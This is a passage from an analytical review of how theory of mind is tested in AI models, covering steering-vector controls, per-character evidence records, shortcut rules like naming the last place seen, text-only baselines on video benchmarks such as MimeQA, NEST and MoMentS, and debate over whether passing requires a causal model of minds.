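Liu and colleagues ran two controls on EgoToM. Random vectors changed no score by more than two points, and subtracting the corrections instead of adding them lowered every score. The model's answers therefore depend on the direction of the corrections.

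Even so, these vectors may not represent belief. The reasoning correction comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, which can differ in more than the beliefs they describe. GPT-4 Turbo wrote EgoToM's right answers knowing what happened next and its wrong answers without knowing, so their wording may also differ. Steering the model without the video would show how much of the gain comes from wording. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the EgoToM vectors also raised the belief score on MMToM-QA from 47.0% to 64.3%.

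Steering may also make a model more likely to give a definite answer. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B described goals in its own words, steering raised the share of true answers only from 76.1% to 78.2%, but the share of informative ones from 14.2% to 45.9%. In some of the paper's examples, the unsteered model just answers that it cannot make an inference.

Even a vector derived from false-belief stories may represent something broader than belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares such stories with stories about outdated photographs, in which someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the question is where it is in the photograph. The answer is the old location, as in a false-belief story, but the question is about a photograph rather than a person's belief.

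Sahin and colleagues calculated steering directions for the text model Qwen2.5-14B from each kind of story. On belief questions, the photograph directions shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. The belief directions shifted it by 20.9 logits, and directions from code snippets shifted it by 15.6. The directions seem to share a signal that a record no longer matches the world. The researchers leave open whether the model also does something specific to beliefs.

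Vectors from outdated photographs or maps would be a good control for VisionToM. If they raised scores on false-belief videos as much as belief vectors do, that would be evidence that the model has a general mechanism for outdated information. If only belief vectors raised scores, that would be better evidence that the model treats beliefs differently from outdated photographs and maps, though far from proof that it has a consistent causal model of minds.

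### Evidence limited to what each character perceived

Another approach controls what information the model may use. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIP-ToM, which keeps a separate record for each character. An event enters the record only if the character saw it, heard it or did it. In one example, a salmon is in the microwave, but Mark has searched only the stove and some cabinets. His record contains the failed searches, which are evidence that the salmon isn't in those places, but nothing about the microwave.

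A language model then compares the possible answers with the relevant record. An event counts as evidence only if the character perceived it and it bears on the question. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, Michael's record includes this only as something she said. If Mary knows that the carrot isn't there, her statement is evidence that she wants to mislead him.

To test whether the separate records matter, Liao and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 50 scenarios. A character sees an object at A, then someone moves it to B or C, in or out of the character's view. GPT-4o always gave the object's true location, but it got the character's belief right in all four versions for only 6% of the scenarios. With PIP-ToM, that rose to 96%. Removing the separate records from PIP-ToM lowered it to 12%, and all 78 errors in the out-of-view versions named the true location,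 the same mistake as answering "purple" when the green door is shut.

PIP-ToM is limited for silent video because it works from a written list of events, not from frames. A person or another system must first watch the video and establish who could see what. Liao and colleagues say they have not tested how well the method copes with errors at that stage, which is where GridToM's models may have failed. Separate records do at least make a model use what it knows about a character's view, which most models failed to do in the Director Task that Zhang and colleagues ran.

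### Would a simple rule pass?

A model could pass every version of Liao and colleagues' test by naming the last place where the character saw the object, which is the new place if the character saw the move and the old place otherwise. The same rule correctly answers GridToM's first-order questions, whether the door is open or shut. Naming the last place the character looked would fail for Mark, because he knows the salmon isn't in the last cabinet he opened.

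MMToM-QA is nearly as easy to pass this way. Liao and colleagues replaced most of PIP-ToM's reasoning with a direct comparison between the character's record and the possible answers. This comparison is slightly more complex than the last-seen rule because it uses failed searches as well as sightings. It could settle 290 of the 300 belief questions and got all 290 right, but it was right on only 66% of the goal questions it could settle.

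The rule that people believe what they last saw is hard to apply to video, which counts in favour of these tests. A model has to identify who could see what, and the models tested in GridToM apparently didn't. But people also change their beliefs without seeing anything new, through inference or what others communicate, and the rule doesn't cover these cases.

A small change to GridToM would expose reliance on the last-seen rule. Suppose yellow's door is shut while white moves from the red room to the purple room, leaving the red door open and closing the purple one. Yellow then opens its own door and sees that the red room and the corridor are empty. Because there are only three rooms, white must be in the purple one, and yellow can work this out without having seen white go there. The last-seen rule would wrongly answer red.

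This video would need two companion videos. The first is needed because a model that answers from everything it was shown, rather than from what yellow could see, would also answer "purple". In it, yellow keeps its door shut, and the correct answer is red. In the second, yellow opens its green door but the red door is closed, so yellow learns nothing and the correct answer is again red. A model that has only learned to link an open green door with knowledge would get this one wrong.

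*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 written false-belief stories, each in 16 versions that vary whether the character is present and which location the story mentions first and last. A model that always picks the last location mentioned can't do well on all of them. Video tests could use a similar control by varying which room appears last on screen.

*LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of long films, could supply a wider range of cases. For each scene, a model records which events a character witnesses, what others tell them, whether they believe it, what they infer and which earlier beliefs they revise. Questions about beliefs that a character inferred or heard from someone else could show whether a tested model relies on the last-seen rule. In a wordless version, characters would have to communicate by pointing or miming, so the tested model would also need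 to understand their gestures.

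## How the levels of questions relate to one another

On MimeQA, models tend to do better on the questions that sound harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 28.4% of the grounding questions correctly, 35.8% of the scene-level ones and 48.5% of the global ones. On NEST the order is reversed. Qwen3.5 27B scored 88.5% on contextual questions, 73.7% on behavioural ones and 65.8% on interpersonal ones. This is partly because a higher level means something different in each benchmark.

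MimeQA orders its questions by the span of time they cover, from a single gesture to a short scene to the whole performance. The content of the questions changes less between levels than the category names suggest. For example, the instructions to annotators include a template for intention questions (scene level) about why a person did something and one for theory of mind questions (global level) about what a person hopes to achieve, so both are about motives.

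NEST orders its questions by how many cues the answer combines, and every question covers a single 12-second clip. Recognising that a child is pointing is a behavioural task. It becomes interpersonal when the model must also recognise that her father responded, because the answer then combines two actions and the connection between them. The contextual level doesn't fit this order well, since a child's age and the room she is in are not parts of a response. A model could mistake a kitchen for a living room and still recognise that the father turned his head.

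Both schemes assume that answering the higher-level questions depends on answering the lower-level ones, so a model that fails at a lower level should also fail at the next. Li and colleagues call recognizing imagined objects a precursor to reasoning about interactions and intentions. If so, scores should fall from one level to the next. If scores rise instead, the model must have another way to reach the higher-level answers, and the wording of the questions is the obvious candidate.

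### Subtracting what the wording gives away

Subtracting each model's text-only score from its score with video gives the number of percentage points that the video added.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 28.4 − 4.4 = 24.0 | 19.0 − 6.5 = 12.5 |
| Temporal | 28.6 − 12.2 = 16.4 | 30.6 − 10.2 = 20.4 |
| Affect | 43.7 − 19.5 = 24.2 | 29.9 − 22.4 = 7.5 |
| Intention | 31.6 − 10.8 = 20.8 | 28.5 − 14.6 = 13.9 |
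| Working memory | 39.0 − 13.0 = 26.0 | 35.1 − 15.6 = 19.5 |
| Social judgment | 51.7 − 25.3 = 26.4 | 43.7 − 33.3 = 10.4 |
| Theory of mind | 54.7 − 32.0 = 22.7 | 45.3 − 32.0 = 13.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26 points higher on theory of mind than on grounding, but once its text-only scores are subtracted, theory of mind falls about one point behind. The video added 24 points on grounding, 21 on scene-level questions and 25 on global ones. For GPT-4o, it added between 12 and 15 points at every level. The gap between theory of mind and grounding nearly disappears for these two models, but not for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gained 14.6 points on grounding and 22.7 on theory of mind. Li and colleagues give no text-only score for o3, which had the widest gap in raw scores (13.1% on grounding and 62.7% on theory of mind).

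A model can guess the right answer from a question's wording and then get the question wrong after seeing the video. InternVL2.5 got about 38 of the 87 social judgment questions right without the video and only 29 with it. Subtracting one score from the other therefore gives the video's net effect, and the video may have helped on more questions than the differences in the table suggest.

Subtraction also doesn't account for how much room the wording left for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 24 of the 75 theory-of-mind questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the video raised its score by 17 questions, a third of the 51 it had missed. On grounding, it guessed only six of 137 correctly, and the video added 33, a quarter of the 131 it had missed. By this measure, theory of mind is ahead again, though by eight percentage points instead of 26. Choosing between the two measures would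 require knowing whether the questions that are easy to guess are also easy to answer from the video, which the published totals don't show.

A newer benchmark supports the explanation that wording inflates the global scores. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 open-ended questions about images and silent videos. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% overall, against 93.1% for people. Without the images and videos it scored 6.6% overall and 4.8% on questions about social understanding, so the wording of these questions reveals little about the answers. Social understanding was the weakest of the four subject areas for 21 of the 25 models. The material is very different from mime, but the results give no sign that models do better on questions about minds than on questions about objects.

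### A ceiling on the upper score

The assumption of dependence can also be tested with arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of lower questions that a model gets right, and *g* the share of upper questions that it can guess from the wording. If the model can reach an upper answer only through the lower one or by guessing, its upper score can be at most

*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*

With grounding as the lower level and theory of mind as the upper, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ceiling is 0.284 + 0.716 × 0.32, or about 51%, but it scored 54.7%. GPT-4o's ceiling is 45%, and it scored 45.3%. Even reaching the ceiling is implausible, because a model would have to answer the theory-of-mind question correctly every time it recognised the imagined object. If o3 guesses as well as those two models, its ceiling is 41%, far below its score of 62.7%. To reach that score, it would have to guess 57% of the theory-of-mind answers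 from the wording.

So o3 probably works out what some characters want without recognising the objects it was asked about. This can happen because a ten-minute performance offers many clues to its plot, and the grounding questions cover only a few of the objects. For example, a viewer who doesn't realise that a mime is holding a violin can still see the audience walk out on him. Understanding a particular event may depend on recognising a particular object, even though one whole category of questions doesn't depend on another.

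### NEST after the same subtraction

Subtracting the text-only scores of Huynh and colleagues changes how the levels compare in NEST too. For Qwen3.5 27B, the video added 33.7 points on the contextual level, 38.3 on the behavioural and 23.8 on the interpersonal. For GPT-5 mini, it added 34.5, 36.5 and 24.6. By this measure, the behavioural level no longer falls below the contextual level, because the models could answer about half of the contextual questions from the wording and answer options alone, but the interpersonal level is still the lowest.

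Within that level, however, the gains vary widely. The video added only 11 to 16 points for these two models on questions about causes and consequences. On questions about whether someone responded at all, it added 39 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 50 for GPT-5 mini, which was GPT-5 mini's largest gain on any type of question in NEST. These last two gains are somewhat inflated because the models' text-only scores were below the 33% expected from random guessing. A question that combines two people's actions is therefore not always harder to answer from the video than one about a single action.

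The interpersonal questions also give away part of the answer to lower-level questions. One of them states that a person runs away and asks whether the other person responds. A model that missed the running in the video can get that information from the question, so failing a behavioural question about the same moment need not make it fail this one. NEST's falling scores are therefore weak evidence that errors at lower levels cause errors at higher ones. Huynh and colleagues chart how Qwen3.5 27B's right and wrong answers change from level to level, but a wrong answer at two levels could mean that one error caused the other or that the clip was hard to see throughout.

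### Correlations from video to video

If understanding a performance depends on recognising its imagined objects, a model should do better on the other questions about a video when it recognises those objects. Li and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy per video in every category, then correlated accuracy on grounding questions with accuracy in the other six categories.

| | Temporal | Affect | Intention | Working memory | Social judgment | Theory of mind |
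|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.33 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-Video | −0.11 | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The paper concludes that grounding often correlates positively with the other categories and that the pattern depends on the model. That reading is generous, since eleven of the 24 correlations are negative, the average is 0.08, and even the highest, 0.33, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Only one of the four correlations between grounding and intention is positive, although one would expect misreading an object to affect answers about intention the most.

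The weak correlations don't refute dependence either. MimeQA has fewer than one and a half grounding questions per video, so a model's grounding accuracy on a video is usually either 0% or 100%, and such coarse scores tend to hide a relationship. Qwen2.5-VL got only nine grounding questions right in the whole benchmark, so the correlation of 0.33 between its grounding and temporal accuracy depends on nine videos at most. Even a real correlation may have another cause, since a clear performer and a simple plot make every kind of question about a video easier.

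### Helping the model with the lower level

Stronger evidence would come from changing the information the model has about the lower level and checking whether its upper-level answer changes. Li and colleagues give one example, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro took the man juggling two imaginary children to be grabbing a trapeze until the question mentioned the children. The misread object seems to have caused the wrong answer here. But this is a single case, chosen as an illustration, and the hint also narrows what could happen next. Giving the model the same hint without the video would show how much of the answer came from the hint.

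Li and colleagues' test with pose labels covers more questions. They used software that recognises 60 everyday actions from body position to label the videos every ten seconds, then added these labels to the prompt for the large version of Qwen2.5-VL, with a warning that the labels might be wrong. They report that grounding rose from 2.3% to 7.0% while theory of mind fell from 52.2% to 34.8%, and describe this as a trade-off between perception and social inference, but the percentages correspond to very small counts.

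| | Without labels | With labels | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1 | 3 | 43 |
| Working memory | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Social judgment | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| Theory of mind | 12 | 8 | 23 |
| All seven categories | 50 | 48 | 297 |

The "critical gain" in grounding is two more correct answers. The largest change is the loss of four correct theory-of-mind answers. Even if no theory-of-mind answer improved at the same time, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. Li and colleagues also found that the software sometimes mislabelled a quarrel as nausea or vomiting, which misled the model. The experiment therefore shows little about what a model would do if it knew what the mime was holding.

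Guo and colleagues helped their models in another way, by running them inside agent software such as Claude Code, where a model can go back and inspect the material again. On a subset of 388 tasks, scores on social questions rose by 7 to 22 points, depending on the model and software. Across the four combinations of model and software, errors from missing a decisive cue fell from 154 to 110, and errors about who or what was in the scene fell from 181 to 147. These results fit the idea that better perception leads to better social answers, but they don't isolate the effect of perception, because the agents also had many more steps in which to reason. Those in Claude Code wrote over 42,000 tokens of reasoning per task.

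### Passing the check and failing the question

A model can also answer a lower-level question correctly and still fail the higher-level one. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*. Their benchmark, EscherVerse, has 8,000 questions about how things move in real-world videos and what people are visibly trying to do. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%, while people averaged 90.6%.

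For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues wrote a check that tested whether the model had seen something it needed for the answer, such as whether an object was present or what action took place. The model received the same 16 frames for the check and the question. Six of the seven models passed 70.5% to 86.0% of the checks but scored 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower on the linked questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, did about equally badly on both (40.5% and 38.0%).

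The paper gives only the two totals for each model, not how often a model that passed a check also answered the linked question. The totals still set a minimum. If a model passes 65 more checks than it answers questions, there must be at least 65 pairs in which it passed the check and failed the question. For the six larger models, that minimum is between 65 and 101 of the 200 pairs. Seeing the necessary object or action was clearly not enough. (Each check covered one necessary element, and a question may need several.)

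This leaves open whether the model needed to see the element to answer the linked question. Testing this requires looking at the pairs in which the model failed the check. If its accuracy on the linked questions in those pairs is no better than chance, answering them depends on passing the check. If its accuracy is much higher, either the model reached the answers another way or the element wasn't necessary.

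Gu and colleagues also compared 50 pairs of questions about the same video, for example one about physical movement and one about intent. Each of three models had scores on the two sets of questions that differed by only 4 to 8 percentage points, or two to four questions, and the researchers found no fixed order of difficulty. Across the 27 models in the main test, scores on all six categories of question were strongly correlated (0.75 to 0.96). These correlations are not evidence that answering one kind of question depends on being able to answer another, since a stronger model is usually better at most things.

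Their training experiment is more informative. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 1,409 questions about either intent or movement, then tested it on 486 questions of each kind. Training on movement raised the movement score by 6.0 points and the intent score by 4.3. Training on intent raised the intent score by 7.3 points but the movement score by only 1.4. We would expect this asymmetry if judging intent draws on judging movement and not the other way round. But the gains on the kind of question the model wasn't trained on amount to only about 21 and seven questions, from one model with two training runs per condition, so the experiment needs to be repeated before it is relied on.

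### Where the errors start

Another approach is to sort wrong answers by cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. An LLM judge assigned the causes, and a second judge from another company put the figure at 72%. More reasoning did little to help with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort reduced the share of question groups it got right every time by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only three in vision.

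Kelly and colleagues' results do not show that perception is also the main source of models' errors on social video. Their study used text and still images, and the most common perceptual mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which included an image. In EscherVerse, human raters attributed only 12% of a sample of errors to perception or recognition. They attributed another 29% to losing track of where and when things happened, which a different set of categories might have counted as perception.

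In Guo and colleagues' results, the share of errors attributed to perception depends on how missed cues are classified. Of the errors on their theory-of-mind questions, 39% came from missing a decisive cue, 23% from misjudging someone's intent, 22% from mistaking an object, a person or a role, and 12% from misreading a movement or sequence. They count missed cues as failures of inference, so perception accounts for 22% of the errors. Counting missed cues as failures of perception would raise that to 61%. Each error also has only one label, so if a model overlooks a glance and therefore gets the motive wrong, the label records one of these mistakes but not that the first led to the second.

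### Linked questions and a supplied answer

To test whether upper answers depend on lower ones, a benchmark would need linked questions about the same event. For the firecracker scene in MimeQA, the lower question could be what the girl threw, and the upper one why the boy is lying on the ground. The model would answer them in separate conversations, so that neither question hints at the other's answer. The benchmark would then report how often the model gets the upper question right when it got the lower one right, and how often when it got the lower one wrong.

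Suppose a model identifies the object in 30 of 100 such scenes, and explains the fall correctly in 24 of those 30 but only 14 of the other 70. The difference between 80% and 20% suggests that explaining the fall depends on identifying the object, but the 70 scenes may simply be harder to see. A second arm of the experiment would therefore state in the question that the girl threw a firecracker. If the model then gets 50 of the 70 right, failing to identify the object caused many of its errors. If it still gets about 14, something else about these scenes is causing them.

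A third arm would state the object but leave out the video. Most people told that a girl threw a firecracker and a boy is lying on the ground can guess the rest. If the model also gets 50 right this way, the hint has replaced the video instead of helping the model understand it.

Each question would also need several attempts. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four near-copies, asked each question six times, and found that failing one only weakly predicted failing the others in its set. If a model's answers vary that much between versions of the same task, a single wrong answer about the firecracker is poor evidence that the model can't recognise it. Conditional scores from single attempts would then make the levels look more independent than they are.

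NEST already has much of the material for such a test. Its annotators identified responses among the actions they had already recorded, so many of its behavioural and interpersonal questions probably concern the same events. Researchers could calculate conditional scores from the models' existing answers. Questions about consequences and about whether someone responded state the first action, and questions about causes state the reaction, so they all fit the arm in which the model receives part of the answer to the lower-level question. The missing arm would need a new version of each question that gives only the time and asks what happened between the two people.

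## Whether a correct answer shows inference about a mind

A test has construct validity to the extent that its score measures the intended ability. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), no easier process should be able to explain success on a theory-of-mind task. This criterion is hard to meet because almost any single correct answer has several simpler explanations.

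### Four explanations of one answer

The clip of the kitchen scene could instead stop as the woman comes back in, after her colleague has moved the lunchbox from the fridge to a cupboard. A model might then be asked "Where will she look for her lunch?", with the fridge and the cupboard as options, and correctly choose the fridge.

A model that correctly says someone will look for their lunch in the fridge may have guessed from the words, since people keep lunch in fridges. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model could predict that someone will look for a fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. A text-only baseline can expose such guessing by giving the model the question without the video. If it still picks the fridge, its original answer is no evidence that it followed the scene.

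A model could also answer correctly from a single frame. The opening shows the lunchbox in the fridge, so a model could answer from that without knowing that anybody moved it. The control is to show the model one frame at a time, including one from the opening. Testing with a frame from the middle of the clip, as Zhang and colleagues did for the triangle animations, would not detect this shortcut.

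A model may answer correctly by recognising the story rather than inferring what a character believes. In the best-known false-belief stories, a person leaves, someone else moves an object, and the person returns and looks for it in the old place. Reversing the frames tests whether a model uses the order of events, but a model can use the order and still give the familiar answer. A better control keeps the outline of the story but changes the correct answer, for example by having the person watch the move through a glass door.

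The remaining explanation is that the model worked out the answer from what the woman saw and wanted. No control shows this directly, but ruling out the other explanations makes it more likely, and that requires several versions of the clip.

| Version of the clip | Correct answer | Guess from the words | Opening frame | Familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge to cupboard, woman away | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
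| Fridge to cupboard, woman watching | Cupboard | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Cupboard to fridge, woman away | Cupboard | Fridge | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Cupboard to fridge, woman watching | Fridge | Fridge | Cupboard | Cupboard |

Each of the three shortcuts gives the right answer in the original version but in only two of the four versions overall, which is no better than chance. A model that tracks what the woman saw gets all four right, but so does one that names the last place where she saw the lunchbox. Detecting that rule would require the extra videos proposed for GridToM.

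The question also reveals that she wants her lunch. Testing whether a model can infer that desire would require a more open question, such as what she will do next. The test would also need a clip in which she eats her lunch before leaving and has no reason to go to either place.

Hu and colleagues point out that readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason, so a story that specifies a glass door hints that the glass matters. A film avoids this hint because the door is just part of the room, but a model may then fail because it didn't notice the glass. Hu and colleagues call this being "wrong for the wrong reasons" and recommend separate controls for incidental demands like noticing the glass. They also note that people do worse on some altered versions of false-belief stories, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that theory of mind is missing.

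### How much a model can learn from questions alone

The text-only baseline is the easiest of these controls to run, but research on videos with dialogue shows that it can understate the problem. IntentBench tests models on 633 videos with sound, using questions about social situations, emotions and lying. In *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, De Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026) examined its 2,689 questions and found 192 broken ones, including some whose official answer was "this is a test". Another check found 616 questions that four small language models all answered correctly from the question and options alone. Removing both groups, which share 18 questions, left 1,899 in the hard version of IntentBench-Prime.

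Easy wrong options in IntentBench were replaced with correct answers to other questions about the same video, in an attempt to prevent guessing. Among the 1,264 changed questions, the share that all four language models could answer from the text rose slightly, from 39.2% to 42.4%. An answer borrowed from another question often doesn't fit the new one, so a reader can rule it out. Models that received the video did worse on the changed questions, however. Qwen2.5-Omni, which also processes sound, fell from 84.7% to 74.8%, probably because the borrowed answers are true of the video.

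De Vries and colleagues then trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on similar questions. One copy received only the questions and options, one also received a written caption of each video, and one received the video and its sound. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hard version of IntentBench-Prime, where guessing gives about 28%.

| Input | Before training | After training |
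|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 46.9 | 62.0 |
| With a caption | 62.1 | 68.6 |
| With video and sound | 63.2 | 69.5 |

The copy trained on questions alone received no video or sound, yet it scored almost as high as the untrained model that received both. The 616 removed questions were only those that all four language models could guess, so even the untrained model still scored well above chance from the text alone. Training then taught the model what correct answers in this collection tend to look like. Its score on the emotion questions rose from 37.7 to 75.8 without video or sound, compared with 86.8 for the copy given both.

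The text-only score of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a benchmark is only a minimum estimate of how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a copy trained on the same questions without the videos would show how much of the improvement from training on MimeQA or BQA came from the videos.

The captions were almost as useful as the videos, although the software wrote them without being given the questions. De Vries and colleagues infer that the model is poor at extracting the details a question requires. Alternatively, most of the questions may require only a general description of the scene. Neither explanation rules out inference about minds, since readers of novels infer motives from descriptions. But the score is not a measure of how well the model interprets a glance or a shrug. All of these results come from one small model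 that newer ones have replaced.

### What pictures added in MoMentS

Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *MoMentS*, took more care over the wrong options. Their benchmark has 2,344 four-option questions about mental states in 168 short films. While annotators wrote the wrong options, a language model tried each question six times without the film, and the software flagged the options if the model was right at least five times. Models could guess 55% to 61% of the answers in a pilot without this check, compared with 35% to 40% in the final benchmark.

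The films have dialogue, so the researchers could compare results from a scene's transcript alone with results from the transcript and video together. This comparison and the guessing test show what the transcript and the video each added for four small models.

| | Question and options only | With transcript | With transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
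| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| LongVA 7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

Larger models gained about as much from the video. LLaVA-Video 72B rose from 62.1% to 67.7% and InternVL2.5 78B from 52.2% to 61.5%. The one person tested scored 86% on a sample of 100 questions. Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that the models still rely mainly on text.

That is true of the total score, but much of the "text" is the question itself. For LLaVA-Video 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the video added more than the dialogue did, even though the comparison favours the dialogue. The transcript was added first, so anything that both the dialogue and the pictures convey counts as a gain from the transcript. But these models gained little from either. Given both the video and the dialogue, LLaVA-Video 7B scored only 12 percentage points higher than it could by guessing.

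Adding the video raised scores most on questions that annotators had marked as depending on body language, by 7.9 points on average, compared with 3.6 on those that depended on speech. So the models used some nonverbal evidence. A version of the test with the pictures but no dialogue would show how well they can answer from that evidence alone.

### Intentions that are not there

A model can use information from a video and still attribute too many mental states to the people in it. Suppose a test has 50 silent clips in which someone waves to get a friend's attention, and the question is whether the person is trying to attract attention. A model that always answers yes scores 100%. A more selective model that recognises 40 of the 50 waves scores 80%, so it looks worse.

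If the test also includes 50 clips in which someone waves away a fly, the model that always says yes gets all of them wrong and drops to 50% overall. If the careful model correctly says no to 45 of them, it rises to 85%, which reverses the ranking. The invalid cues in Motion2Mind, the clips without a reaction in NEST and the drifting triangles in the Frith-Happé set serve the same purpose as the fly clips. Many of MimeQA's questions presuppose that there is a motive or feeling to find, so they don't penalize a model that always supplies one.

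*VISTA* (Aparcedo, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports "semantic-intent inflation", a tendency of models to read intention and emotion into purely physical scenes. The study tested 11 open models on about 12,000 pairs of videos and captions. The evidence for this tendency is indirect, because the models had to draw a box around the person, animal or object that the caption described, not identify anyone's intentions.

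In one example from *VISTA*, the caption describes an adult leaning on a white table on a stage. The person at the table is a child, and the model drew its box around an adult instead. Aparcedo and colleagues think the model read too much social meaning into the scene. A simpler explanation is that it chose an adult because the caption used the word "adult". Their interpretation may be right, but *VISTA* does not measure how often models infer intentions that aren't there.

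Evidence for a related tendency in still images is firmer. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) collected captions for 664 pictures with no visible person in them. Asked to guess in one sentence what might be happening, people mentioned a person in 12.5% of their captions, while 22 open models given the same instructions did so in 48.8%. The models mentioned people mostly when the pictures showed objects that people use, such as tools and tableware, and far less when they showed animals or plants. The models seem to have inferred an unseen person from objects, for example by describing a laid table as someone's dinner, more often than they hallucinated a visible one.

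The study also shows why a test needs ordinary items as well as negative controls. A model that never mentions people would agree with a randomly chosen human caption 87.5% of the time on pictures without people, but only 6.9% of the time on pictures with people.

Part of the problem is how the models write, rather than what they can tell from the picture. When eight of the models chose between two captions, they penalised the mention of an absent person more strongly than human judges did. Training on examples of such preferences also worked on 14 models that had not helped create them, reducing their mentions of absent people from 46.4% to 10.4%. The training didn't significantly change how well the models agreed with people on pictures that contained someone.

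Madinei and colleagues studied the presence of people, not their intentions, but their method would suit silent video. If a model described two drifting triangles as friends, researchers could ask it to choose between that description and a plain one. If it chose the plain one, its first description would reflect its storytelling more than its interpretation of movement.

### Whether theory of mind requires a theory

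Even if a model passed every control, researchers could still disagree about what that showed, because they disagree about what theory of mind is. Hu and colleagues distinguish between two standards, matching people's answers and reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. In their analogy, a multiplication lookup table that gains a new entry after every mistake will give more and more correct products without learning to multiply.

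Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the stricter view but don't require a system to compute as humans do. They require it to have a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. That model must be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, so that it works in different settings; and consistent, so that its predictions and explanations of actions fit together.

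Their tests use text. In ContainerWorld, a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the prompt states what he likes and what he believes is inside. GPT-4o was asked which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. A model that weighs beliefs, desires and distance fitted its answers better than any simpler model did, so GPT-4o passed the test of coherence. The test is fairly easy, since "box" is the right answer 85% of the time.

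MovieWorld has the same structure as ContainerWorld but is set at a film festival. One film starts in five minutes and another in 90, and the man has beliefs about their genres. If GPT-4o applied one general model, its predictions in the two settings should have matched closely. The overall correlation was only 0.48, with 0.78 for inferences about what the man believed and 0.18 for inferences about what he liked.

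Muchovej and colleagues tested consistency by asking GPT-4o to explain an action and then checking the explanation against the model's own predictions. For example, if GPT-4o infers that the man went to the later film because he likes romances and thought it was a romance, then given that taste and belief, it should predict that he goes to the later film. A consistent model passes even if its idea of human motives is strange. GPT-4o often failed in both settings.

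The best argument for this standard concerns untested situations. A system with a causal model of minds should make reasonable judgments in unfamiliar settings, whereas one that has learned many separate patterns may fail where none of them apply. Its past scores don't show where those failures will occur.

The best argument on the other side is that people don't have to meet this standard. We credit a friend with theory of mind because the friend usually understands others, and we don't check how the friend does it. Psychologists still disagree about the process. According to Hu and colleagues, people may reason from a theory of behaviour, simulate what they would do themselves, or link visible features directly to mental states. If a model succeeds reliably across sufficiently different tasks, a lookup table becomes an implausible explanation, and it is unclear what a further requirement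 would add. Hu and colleagues favour studying the computation, but they cite work by Strachan and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection.

Muchovej and colleagues' results don't settle this dispute, because their evidence is also behavioural. GPT-4o's answers changed between two settings that were meant to be equivalent, so its performance was unreliable by either standard. But the settings may not be fully equivalent, because a sensible observer might weigh an 85-minute wait for a film differently from a 50-step walk. A correlation for people would show how much of the difference is reasonable, but the paper doesn't give one. The tests date from November 2024 and cover a single model, so they don't show whether the models of 2026 would fail in the same way.

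Sahin and colleagues looked for the computation behind the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. One group of attention heads produces a signal common to false-belief stories, outdated photographs and program code, and a later group retrieves the answer. When the researchers removed the signal during false-belief stories, the later heads shifted their attention from the object's old location towards its current one. The model's answers therefore don't come only from memorised stories, but much of the machinery that produces them also handles problems that don't involve minds.

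People seem to process false beliefs differently from false photographs, since one region of the human brain responds much more to the beliefs, although researchers dispute how specialised that region is. Whether a model needs a similar distinction depends on what the test is meant to show. General machinery for tracking outdated records is enough if the aim is only reliable answers, because a false belief is an outdated record. To show that the model has a causal model of minds, a test must also check whether the same machinery connects the belief to what the person wants and does.

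### What each standard requires of video tests

If reliable performance is enough to show that a model infers mental states, video benchmarks most need varied footage, including newly filmed scenes that could not have been in any model's training data. They also need human scores for the same clips. A high average on one type of footage would be weak evidence of reliability, because Gemini 3.0 Pro performed unevenly across the Director Task and the triangle animations.

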